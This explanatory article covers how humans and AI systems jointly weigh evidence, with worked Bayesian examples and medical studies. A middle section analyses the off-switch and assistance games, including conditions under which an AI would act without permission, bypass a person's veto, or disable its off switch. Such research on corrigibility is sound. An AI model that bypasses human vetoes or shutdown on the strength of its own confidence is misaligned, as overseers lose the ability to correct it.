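# How humans and AI systems can assess evidence and make decisions together under uncertainty

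## What humans and AI need in common to reason about evidence

A person and an AI system reason jointly about evidence when each forms a judgement on the same uncertain question and the two judgements must lead to a single decision. The question has a true answer that neither knows for certain, such as whether a patient has a particular disease, whether a study belongs in a review, or whether a machine has a fault. Each usually has some information that the other lacks, and each makes its own kinds of mistakes. Both aim to find the right answer. Uncertainty about what the person wants is a different problem with its own literature.

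*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes the task using a set of possible cases, a set of possible answers, and a loss, which is a number for how bad each error is. The person and the AI system each make a prediction on every case. A protocol, the rules on who consults whom and how, then turns the two predictions into a team output. That output may be one of the two predictions or something neither party proposed at the start, such as an average of two estimates or a third diagnosis.

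Doctors have tried this under controlled conditions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The model produced its own list of diagnoses, then a synthesis of where it and the physician agreed and differed. Researchers who review the medical literature could use a second reader in a similar way. A single person screening abstracts has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, suggest that adding an AI system as a second screener could lower it. Intelligence analysts are further behind. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports plans, for the coming years, for software that helps to draft key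 judgements and compares drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect forecasting to be among AI's future roles. Engineers face the same task whenever a monitoring system flags a machine that they can also inspect in person.

### Why two competent parties can do worse than one

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analyze a mathematical model of a worker who has some evidence of her own and receives an AI system's assessment. They prove that if she weighs both correctly, her decisions are at least as accurate as either party's alone, and more accurate unless the AI system's evidence already contains all of hers. So in this model, if the team is less accurate than one of them would be alone, it is because she combined the evidence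 incorrectly.

Researchers say a human-AI team shows synergy (or complementarity) when it performs better than either the person or the AI system would alone. On average, experiments do not find synergy, though the team usually outperforms the unaided person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists some of the ways teams fall short: people accept a wrong recommendation because the system looks authoritative, reject a right one because they do not understand it, step in where the AI system was already doing better, or fail to step in when it meets an unfamiliar case.

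When a person and an AI system agree, the team normally adopts their shared answer and does no better or worse than either would alone. Whether the team outperforms both therefore depends on how it settles their disagreements. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the exact condition. A team that never departs from an agreed answer outperforms both of its members if and only if it mostly settles disagreements in favor of the party that is right. The overruled party must be wrong more often than right both when the team sides with the person and when it sides with the AI system.

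They then reviewed seven clinical studies, some with real AI systems and some with simulated ones, and found synergy in three. In one of the studies without synergy, radiologists read knee MRI scans alone, then gave a final answer after seeing the output of a simulated AI system. They were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the system, which was right 80% of the time. The radiologists and the system disagreed in 507 of the recorded decisions. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of these, although the system was right in 238 of the 440. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which people gradually get out of the habit of correcting a strong AI system. The counts fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the radiologists freely overruled the system but could not tell which of its answers were wrong. The largest gain came in a study of spinal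 X-rays, where orthopaedists were right 79% of the time alone, a real AI system 78%, and the two together 88%. None of this was a controlled test of the theory, but the results do suggest that the difficulty lies in judging when to accept the AI's answer.

The opposite error can do far more harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a purported AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Accuracy fell less among more experienced radiologists, but it still fell.

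People can become much more accurate with AI help and still fall short of the accuracy they could have reached. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with the help of one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. Yet participants gave the AI system's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the people it helped. The physicians in Everett's study came closer to the model's own accuracy. They scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when the physicians went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The model alone scored 87%, but its lead was not statistically significant.

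If a human and an AI err on the same cases, neither can correct much of the other's work, however their judgments are weighted. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the example of two radiologists who trained at one institution and learned the same rules of thumb. The paper analyzes methods that merge finished answers and confidence levels; a conversation that produces a new answer might do better. It is also easy to count evidence twice when both parties hold it.

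The radiologists, like most of these teams, had no way to tell how reliable the other party's judgement was on the case in front of them. The usual cues, such as confident language and well-structured argument, are poor guides. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that these cues make it harder for analysts to judge whether an AI system has any understanding of what it is saying. A number that both parties use in the same way is a better guide, provided that somebody checks it against outcomes.

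### A common scale for belief

A probability here means a degree of belief. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 20% is as confident in it as in drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red. A patient either has a disease or does not, so a 20% probability of disease describes what someone knows about the patient, and two people who know different things can give different probabilities without either being wrong. People and AI systems can work together without settling whether the AI believes anything in the human sense, as long as it states probabilities that people can score. Marchal and colleagues similarly define epistemic AI agents by what the systems do, which is to pursue goals of knowledge on their own and change what others know. They set aside the dispute over whether such systems have justified beliefs.

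Odds express the same belief by dividing the probability that the claim is true by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a test comes out positive in 90% of people with a disease and 15% of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 6. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't help decide whether the claim is true, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. If someone has a 20% chance of having the disease before the test, the odds are 0.25, and a positive result raises them to 0.25 × 6 =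 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. Two people who start from different probabilities can still agree on the likelihood ratio, so they can discuss the evidence without first agreeing on the conclusion.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the log-odds after the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms, the example becomes −1.39 + 1.79 = 0.40 (0.41 if the terms are not rounded first). Kong and colleagues build their model on this scale because independent pieces of evidence add up on it.

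Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated doctor gives each of 100 patients a 60% probability of having a disease, about 60 of them will have it. A single case can't show whether someone is calibrated.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast that a patient has a disease scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the patient has it and 0.36 if not. Unlike calibration, the Brier score also depends on how well forecasts separate sick patients from healthy ones. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have the disease. A doctor who tells every patient "20%" is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which patients are sick, and averages 0.16. A colleague who runs a diagnostic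 test and updates by Bayes' rule is just as well calibrated but averages about 0.09, because the test helps distinguish between them.

### Chance and missing knowledge

A probability of 50% can reflect either chance in the world or missing knowledge. Before a fair coin is tossed, nobody can do better than 50%. Once it has landed under someone's hand, 50% is still the right figure for everyone who has not looked, but the result now exists and looking would reveal it. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, from the Latin for dice, and the second kind epistemic.

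The difference between missing knowledge and chance matters for joint work because another party can supply missing knowledge but not the result of a toss that hasn't happened yet. Whether a bearing already has a crack is an epistemic question, and someone may have checked. How many more hours a cracked bearing will run is partly a matter of chance, so two parties who pool everything they know may still end up with a wide range. Better sensors also let people know some of what had looked like chance. So if either party reports only "50%", the other still needs to know whether more evidence would change that estimate.

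### What makes a practice shared

A shared epistemic practice is a rule that both the person and the AI system follow for stating, weighing, exchanging or checking beliefs. For example, each party might write down its own probability before reading the other's. The practice is truly shared only if each party can also check that the other follows the rule, and if following it leaves a record.

Everett's trial had a similar rule, but neither the model nor the physicians always followed it. The model had standing instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Physicians who went first pasted the case and their own answers into the system together, and when the researchers later read the transcripts, they saw signs that the model's analysis had relied on those answers. A physician using the system could hardly have noticed this. Six of the 70 physicians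 also departed from the procedure on at least one case, for instance by leaving their own answers out of what they pasted. Both problems would have been hard to find if the study had not kept full transcripts.

Records also matter because a team's performance can only be assessed afterwards. Ferrario and colleagues note that nobody can measure at the moment of decision whether a team is doing better than its members, because the measurement requires the true answer. It also requires both parties' predictions, the protocol and the team output, and ordinary working documents seldom include all of these. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the alternative hypotheses and source biases an analyst considered are usually left out of the finished report. The rules that Flemyng and colleagues set out for Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews of health research, and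 three partner organisations partly fill this gap. Under these rules, authors should report any AI use that makes or suggests a judgement, with the tool, its version, the date, the purpose and the known limitations. The rules apply only to the human authors, so they create a record but do not yet make record-keeping a practice that humans and AI share.

There is no agreed standard called "shared epistemic practice". The term covers work from medicine, statistics, machine learning, intelligence analysis and philosophy, much of which is still at the proposal stage. Ferrario and colleagues find that research on human-AI teams lacks a clear theoretical position. Flemyng and colleagues expect their guidance to keep changing as the evidence does. Marchal and colleagues want AI agents whose claims can be refuted, and technical systems that track where information came from. Hila (2024), in *The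 Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, proposes norms for individuals, organisations and legislators.

The human and the AI system first set the question, then judge it separately. They assess the evidence together, state how uncertain they are, exchange judgements and deal with any disagreement. They then combine their judgements, or one defers to the other. They use the resulting probability to make a decision, and later check that decision against what happened.

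### The production line

In a hypothetical example, an engineer and an AI system must decide whether to stop a production line because one of its machines may have a fault. Before seeing any evidence from that day, both put the probability of a fault at 10%. Three pieces of relevant evidence then become available.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for a fault | Who has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration reading | 4 | Engineer and AI system |
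| Inspection of the machine | 3 | Engineer only |
| Maintenance logs | 2 | AI system only |

A vibration reading like this one is four times as probable from a faulty machine as from a sound one, and the other two ratios work the same way. The three items are independent given the machine's true state, which means that someone who already knew whether it was faulty could not use one item to help predict the others.

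A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The engineer has the vibration reading and the inspection, so the engineer's odds are 1/9 × 4 × 3 = 1.33, a probability of 57%. The AI system has the vibration reading and the logs, so its odds are 1/9 × 4 × 2 = 0.89, a probability of 47%. In log-odds, the engineer's sum is −2.20 + 1.39 + 1.10 = 0.29 and the AI system's is −2.20 + 1.39 + 0.69 = −0.12. Each has reasoned correctly from the evidence it holds, but their probabilities are on opposite sides of 50%.

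## Uncertainty in human-compatible AI and what it leaves out

The engineer and the AI system on the production line have the same goal and disagree only about whether the machine has a fault. The best-known theory of how an AI system should treat a person's judgement starts from a different problem, in which the system is uncertain about what the person wants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell set out this theory in *Human Compatible* (2019). An AI system with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He proposes leaving the system uncertain about its objective.

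In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate the proposal as three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain about those preferences. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, had already given the idea a mathematical form. Researchers now usually call the model an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and each sees its state and the other's actions. A parameter, θ, describes what the person values. She knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, so the robot does well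 only if she does.

The robot learns about θ from the person's behaviour. Each action has a likelihood ratio for one goal over another, which the robot uses to update its belief by Bayes' rule. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, makes the same kind of inference but assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. In an assistance game, she also gains when the robot understands her goal, so she has a reason to choose actions that reveal it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) attributes the word "cooperative" in the model's original name to this incentive.

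Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the incentive with office supplies. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that saw this would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

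A person's inaction is also evidence of what she wants. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person doesn't pick up the tomatoes, as she would if she wanted soup, so the robot can tell that she doesn't want it.

In all these examples, θ is the only thing that one party knows and the other does not. This restriction makes the mathematics much simpler, since the robot needs to track only the visible state of the world and its current belief about θ. It also means the robot has no evidence of its own to report.

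### Why an uncertain machine leaves the off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to examine when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action whose value to the person, U, may be positive or negative. The person knows U, but the machine does not. The machine can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. Waiting is a form of deference, which means adopting another party's judgement, or leaving a decision to them, because it is theirs.

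If the machine acts at once, it expects E[U], the average of U over everything it considers possible. Since it can also switch itself off, the best it can do alone is max(E[U], 0), the larger of the two. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0) in every case and E[max(U, 0)] on average. The gain from deferring is therefore

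E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average cannot be below either E[U] or 0. The gain is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same argument shows that free information never has negative expected value. Here the information is the person's yes or no, which works like a perfect test of whether the action is worth taking.

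Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A perfect judge lets the good action through and blocks the bad one, so deferring to her yields 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If she errs at rate e on good and bad actions alike, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring then yields 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 10(0.6 − e). At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting, so the machine has no incentive to defer. If she errs more often, acting has the higher expected value by the machine's estimate. The break-even point is 0.4 because the machine, acting alone, would be wrong 40% of the time.

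The two kinds of error need not be equally likely or equally harmful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any belief the machine may hold and any pattern of human error. Deferring is better than acting when the expected harm the person would prevent exceeds the expected benefit she would wrongly block. A person who stops nearly every dangerous action may therefore be worth consulting even if she also stops many harmless ones.

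The original paper makes a milder assumption about human error, that people go wrong mainly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is σ² × S − |μ| × C, where S measures how steeply her chance of approving the action rises with its value, and C is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine therefore has more incentive to defer when it is more uncertain, and less when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

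So the result depends on how sure the machine is, and the machine's confidence can be wrong. Suppose it gives the action a 95% chance of being good when the right figure is still 60%, and the person errs 10% of the time. By its own estimate, acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring would have been worth 5. Making the machine as unsure as possible would not solve this, because a machine that always defers is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence warrants, but the game includes no check that it is.

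### What shared evidence changes

People err for different reasons, and the machine can address only some of them. The off-switch paper's example of a poor judge is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. No explanation would make a toddler good at deciding when the car should stop. But if an adult makes the wrong call because she has not seen a sensor reading, the machine can show it to her.

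Suppose the same action is worth +10 or −10, but the person errs 45% of the time because she lacks facts that the machine has. The machine's 60% estimate already takes those facts into account. Its remaining uncertainty depends on something only she knows, such as whether a delay that day would matter. Deferring yields 10(0.6 − 0.45) = 1.5, less than the 2 from acting, so the machine prefers to act. If a clear report of the facts cuts her error rate to 10%, deferring yields 5 and the machine prefers to defer. Its preference changes only because she knows more when she decides, since its goal and its belief about the action stay the same.

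The numbers are invented, but they show what a report has to achieve. The report raises the expected value from 2 to 5, so it is worth making as long as producing it uses up less than 3. It must also bring her error rate below 40%, because above that the machine does better by acting. If the report merely persuades her to adopt the machine's estimate, she will approve the action every time, and deferring will be worth 2, no more than acting. The report has to contain facts that she can combine with her own knowledge, and she has to give them enough weight, which the people in Kong and colleagues' study did not. Her error rate with the report, assumed here to be 10%, therefore has to be measured.

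A report can also fail because the person does not realise she has received one. Tong (2026) observes in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* that assistance games model the machine's ignorance of what the person wants but not the person's ignorance of what the machine has found out. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator on the floor cannot see. She puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. A safe retrieval is worth +430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects the plan to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let it go ahead.

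The robot can ask her to review the plan, but asking lowers the payoff by 100. If she treats the request as routine, she still thinks the plan is worth +49 and approves it. The robot gains nothing by asking, so it does not ask, and the stack falls. If both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she learns about the bracket from the request and stops the retrieval. Averaged over Tong's assumptions, including a 50% chance that the operator would want to stop a hazardous retrieval, this shared rule is worth 96 more per round than always going ahead.

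The robot in this model can only proceed or ask. A robot that could cancel its own plan would avoid the accident without any signal, so communication would often be less necessary than the example suggests. Still, the example shows that the error-rate calculation depends on the person knowing what a request for review means. If the robot asks about everything, its requests lose that meaning. Without an agreed rule, the operator in Tong's model can still learn from outcomes, but she does so by seeing loads dropped. The robot can also keep asking while she ignores it, so that she takes its requests seriously in later rounds. This is worthwhile if the robot thinks it likely enough that she would want to intervene.

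### When private information works against deference

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a person and an AI may do best if the AI sometimes bypasses her, even when she is perfectly rational and the AI has exactly the same goals. The paper changes one assumption of the original off-switch game, so that the person no longer knows everything relevant to the action's value, and she and the AI each see only part of the situation.

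In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the AI knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and the payoffs from running it are as follows.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
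| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The pair then averages 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the average rises to 7/4. This is the only optimal arrangement. The AI bypasses her veto on legacy code because running it loses at most 1, and because she can then infer from its waiting that the code is modern.

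The conflict would disappear if the AI could tell her "legacy" or "modern" before she decided. She would then allow exactly the two combinations with positive payoffs, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can report everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies.

Partial reporting is less reliable. The same paper describes a game in which the AI may make one common finding or either of two others, which can be as rare as one likes. If the AI cannot send any signal, it always waits, and the pair averages 7.5. With two signals, it can wait after either rare finding, tell the person which one it was, and act without asking after the common one. The average rises to 9.75, although the AI now seldom waits. With three signals, it can report every finding, so it can go back to always waiting, and the average reaches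 10.25.

The two-signal step is weaker than the paper presents it. With the printed payoffs, the AI could also wait every time, using one signal for the first rare finding and the other for the remaining two findings, and the pair would still average 9.75. If the payoff for acting on the common finding in the third of the person's four situations were raised by half, bypassing her would do better than waiting. The result therefore holds for slightly different payoffs, and limited communication can reduce deference but does not always do so.

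Giving the person more information can have the same effect. In a variant of the file example, the AI waits for permission with both types of code when she sees only the first digit of her system's version number. Once she sees the full number, the best policy is for the AI to run one type without asking. The pair's average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so she benefits even though she loses a veto. This assumes she works out what the AI's waiting implies. If she ignores it, extra information can lower the average payoff, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in one of the paper's examples.

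These small games were built to prove that such cases can occur, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often they do in practice. They also warn that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, including her wish to keep the final say. For humans and AI systems deciding together, the safest reading is that reports should be complete enough for the decision at hand, because the benefits do not increase steadily as reports become more complete.

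### What the games assume about people

In the off-switch game, the person is the machine's only source of information about the goal, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. If the machine could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, collect the information, and then decide for itself. They add in a footnote that the person and the machine may have different information about the world, so even a machine that knew the person's goal exactly could choose something the person knows to be disastrous. The model does not include this possibility.

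The machine also needs a model of how often people go wrong, and some errors in that model do more harm than others. In the running example, a machine that estimates a well-informed person's error rate at 45% when it is 10% will act without her and get 2 instead of 5. The opposite mistake does less harm, because the machine defers and gets 1.5 instead of 2. Underrating her is also harder to correct. In Tong's model, a machine that goes ahead without asking doesn't find out whether she would have intervened, so it learns nothing about her from the decision.

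Standard models that treat people as nearly rational can be very inaccurate. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models of how people build houses in Minecraft. Two assumed that players choose moves to maximise their reward, and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. Models trained to imitate recorded play predicted the players' moves much better, and combining imitation with planning also matched the players' pace.

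A robot can also misread a person who makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. When the person moves, a sideways move is the only sensible one for shape A, while sideways and upward moves are equally good for shape B. A robot that assumes she acts as if she were alone gives the sideways move a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of A. If it started at 25% for A, its odds go from 1/3 to 2/3, which is a probability of 40%. It still favours B and will build B whatever she does next. The robot can avoid this mistake by treating her move as a message. Someone who wanted B would have moved upward, since that move fits no other goal, so a sideways move points to A.

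People sometimes have no definite preference between two options. Developers often train language models on choices between pairs of answers, and the people choosing usually have to pick one. Someone who regards the two as incomparable may then pick differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to the machine, which lowers its incentive to defer to her, although she has made no mistake. They conclude that the machine's model must allow for options that a person cannot compare. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a related case, in which the person returns both options whenever their values are too close for her to tell apart. Questions of fact raise a similar problem when someone has to answer yes or no and cannot say that the evidence is inconclusive.

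### How far researchers can solve these games

For years assistance games were mostly a theoretical tool, because finding the best policy requires planning over every belief the machine might hold. Earlier studies worked with fewer than 20 possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft game with more than 10^400, in which an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. Their algorithm extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, with a neural network that predicts both the goal and the person's next moves. The algorithm uses those predictions to search ahead.

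In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of each house and saved the simulated player about 65 actions out of roughly 245. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant's help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The new assistant also learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

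This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from behaviour and be useful while still unsure of it. Both parties could see every block and only the plan was hidden, so the result provides no evidence about disputed facts. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method might be used to train language models, with chat messages as the moves and a second model judging whether the task is complete, but they did not build it.

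*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. In each round, the person sees a hidden state and the assistant sees only what she does. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which is an open question. The hidden state could be a fact or a preference, but only the person ever has private information, so the assistant still has nothing to tell her.

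Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve a narrower class of games exactly, with little computation. Their method works when the person and the robot can each arrive at the same unambiguous match between goals and actions, so that a single move reveals the goal. They tested it on the block-building task. Few real decisions allow such a match, though an agreed meaning for a request, like the one in Tong's warehouse, serves the same purpose.

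### What the theory supplies and what a joint practice must add

The theory of assistance games supplies:

- a reason for a machine to accept correction, which holds as long as the machine is suitably unsure and the person's judgement is good enough;
- a way to treat what people do, and what they leave undone, as evidence;
- a method for calculating when a person's errors outweigh the benefit of asking her, and how much a report that reduces those errors is worth;
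- a proof that a machine able to report everything it has observed can always defer without lowering the expected payoff.

A joint practice must add:

- **Uncertainty over facts.** The engineer and the AI system need probabilities for the fault itself, separate from the question of how bad a breakdown or a needless stop would be, which sets the probability at which stopping is worthwhile.
- **Two-way reporting.** The engineer has the inspection and the AI system has the maintenance logs, so each has something to tell the other. Both need to report the evidence as well as the conclusion, with calibrated probabilities, and to agree beforehand on what a request for review means.
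- **Checks on the machine's own beliefs.** The games take the machine's probabilities as given, and an overconfident machine stops deferring just when it most needs correction. Someone has to compare its probabilities, and its estimates of how often people err, with what actually happens. The person's probabilities need the same check, particularly where she is the one deciding whether to defer to the machine.

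## Setting the question and judging separately first

Comparing the engineer's 57% with the AI system's 47% makes sense only if both figures use the same definition of a fault. The comparison is also much more informative if neither had seen the other's figure. The first two steps of joint work are therefore to agree on the question and then to judge it separately.

### Writing a question that somebody can settle

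Two careful parties can answer "Is the machine all right?" differently without disagreeing about anything, because one may mean that the machine will last the shift and the other that none of its parts is worn. A more precise version is: "At 9:00 on 3 March, is any part of the machine outside the limits in the maker's manual? The maintenance team will settle this by opening the machine immediately if the line stops, and otherwise at the service on 6 March or when the machine breaks down, whichever comes first."

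The two parties also list the rival hypotheses:

- a bearing fault
- a fault only in some other part
- no fault, and the vibration is real (from a heavy load, for example)
- no fault, and the vibration sensor is misreading

The list covers every possibility without overlap, so the four probabilities must add up to 100%. The probability of a fault, which started at 10%, is the sum of the first two.

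The revised question is about the machine's condition now because stopping the line would prevent a breakdown and make a forecast of one impossible to score. It also specifies a check that will happen whatever the two decide. The check is imperfect because a part could wear out between 3 and 6 March.

Poor wording can produce a disagreement that looks factual. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play panels of experts and compared their estimates with those of human experts. One item concerned the ransom that victims of a cyberattack pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. In each of two panels, four of the five simulated experts multiplied these figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, but the item was about the amount paid by those who pay. After the researchers reworded it, one model's estimates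 stayed within 6% of the human median. The other model's estimates also started close but rose to 1.7 times the human figure in the most extreme scenario, so the wording explained most but not all of the gap.

Outside reviewers can catch problems with the questions early. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends that two independent specialists read every question first. It also suggests asking in familiar units, such as how many of 20 patients would recover.

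### Two private first judgements

Each party then writes down a probability and the reasons for it before seeing the other's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that hides the language model's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence from 0 to 100%. On the production line, the engineer would record a 57% probability of a fault, based on the vibration reading (likelihood ratio 4) and the inspection (likelihood ratio 3).

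The AI system should also form its judgment without seeing the person's answer. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, the model was told to judge independently, but when physicians went first, it sometimes drew on their answers. Its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases. When the model went first, the figure was 3% of 29 cases, even though those physicians had read its list before writing their own. The researchers drew this small sample after the trial, but the gap is wide. It is therefore safer to give the model only the question and the evidence, in a fresh session.

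Judging separately helps keep the two parties' errors independent. Suppose each party is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of questions and are both wrong on 4%, so about 6% of their shared answers are wrong. If one copies the other's answer on half of the questions, they agree on 84% and are both wrong on 12%, so about 14% of their shared answers are wrong. Each is as accurate as before, but their agreement is weaker evidence, and they disagree on only half as many questions.

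Judging separately doesn't make judgments independent if the parties share the same blind spots. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three language models forecast 202 questions separately, then read each other's reasons and revise. Groups of three different models reduced their error by about 4%, while groups of three copies of one model did not improve. The improvement was statistically significant in only one of the two conditions with different models, so the result is modest, but it fits the idea that a second opinion helps when it comes from a different source.

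### Who goes first

Many systems show the AI's recommendation first. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies in which this order made people faster and more confident, but also more likely to stick to the AI's answer. When people answered first, they accepted fewer wrong recommendations. But radiologists who answered first used the AI's advice less, even where it was more accurate than they were.

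Everett's trial compared the two orders. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone was more accurate than the unaided physicians, so relying on it usually helped. Relying on a less accurate system would do harm, as it did for the radiologists who received wrong suggestions about mammograms.

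Answering before the model also takes longer. Among physicians who followed the instructions, those who answered first spent 723 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for those who answered after the model.

The other drawback is that people can become attached to their first answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* leaves open whether its procedure would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or entrench a wrong first view. The radiologists reading knee scans also answered first and seldom gave up their answers, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether answering first was the reason.

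Recording a first answer also doesn't stop people from following the AI too readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI system's, and on average moved about halfway towards it. They did this whether it made their estimate better or worse, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. But recording the first answer does ensure that there is a record of the change, which is why researchers use this order. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls it a classic design, in which the difference between the first and final answers measures reliance. A working team can keep the same record, and if the person and the AI judge at the same time, neither has to go first.

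### Evidence for each option, without a recommendation

In hypothesis-driven decision support, also called evaluative AI, the system shows evidence for and against every option and leaves the choice to the person. Le and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison with other designs. They asked 302 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A simple statistical model scored features such as age and location by their "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction.

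| What participants saw | Brier score | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | Rejected the model's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
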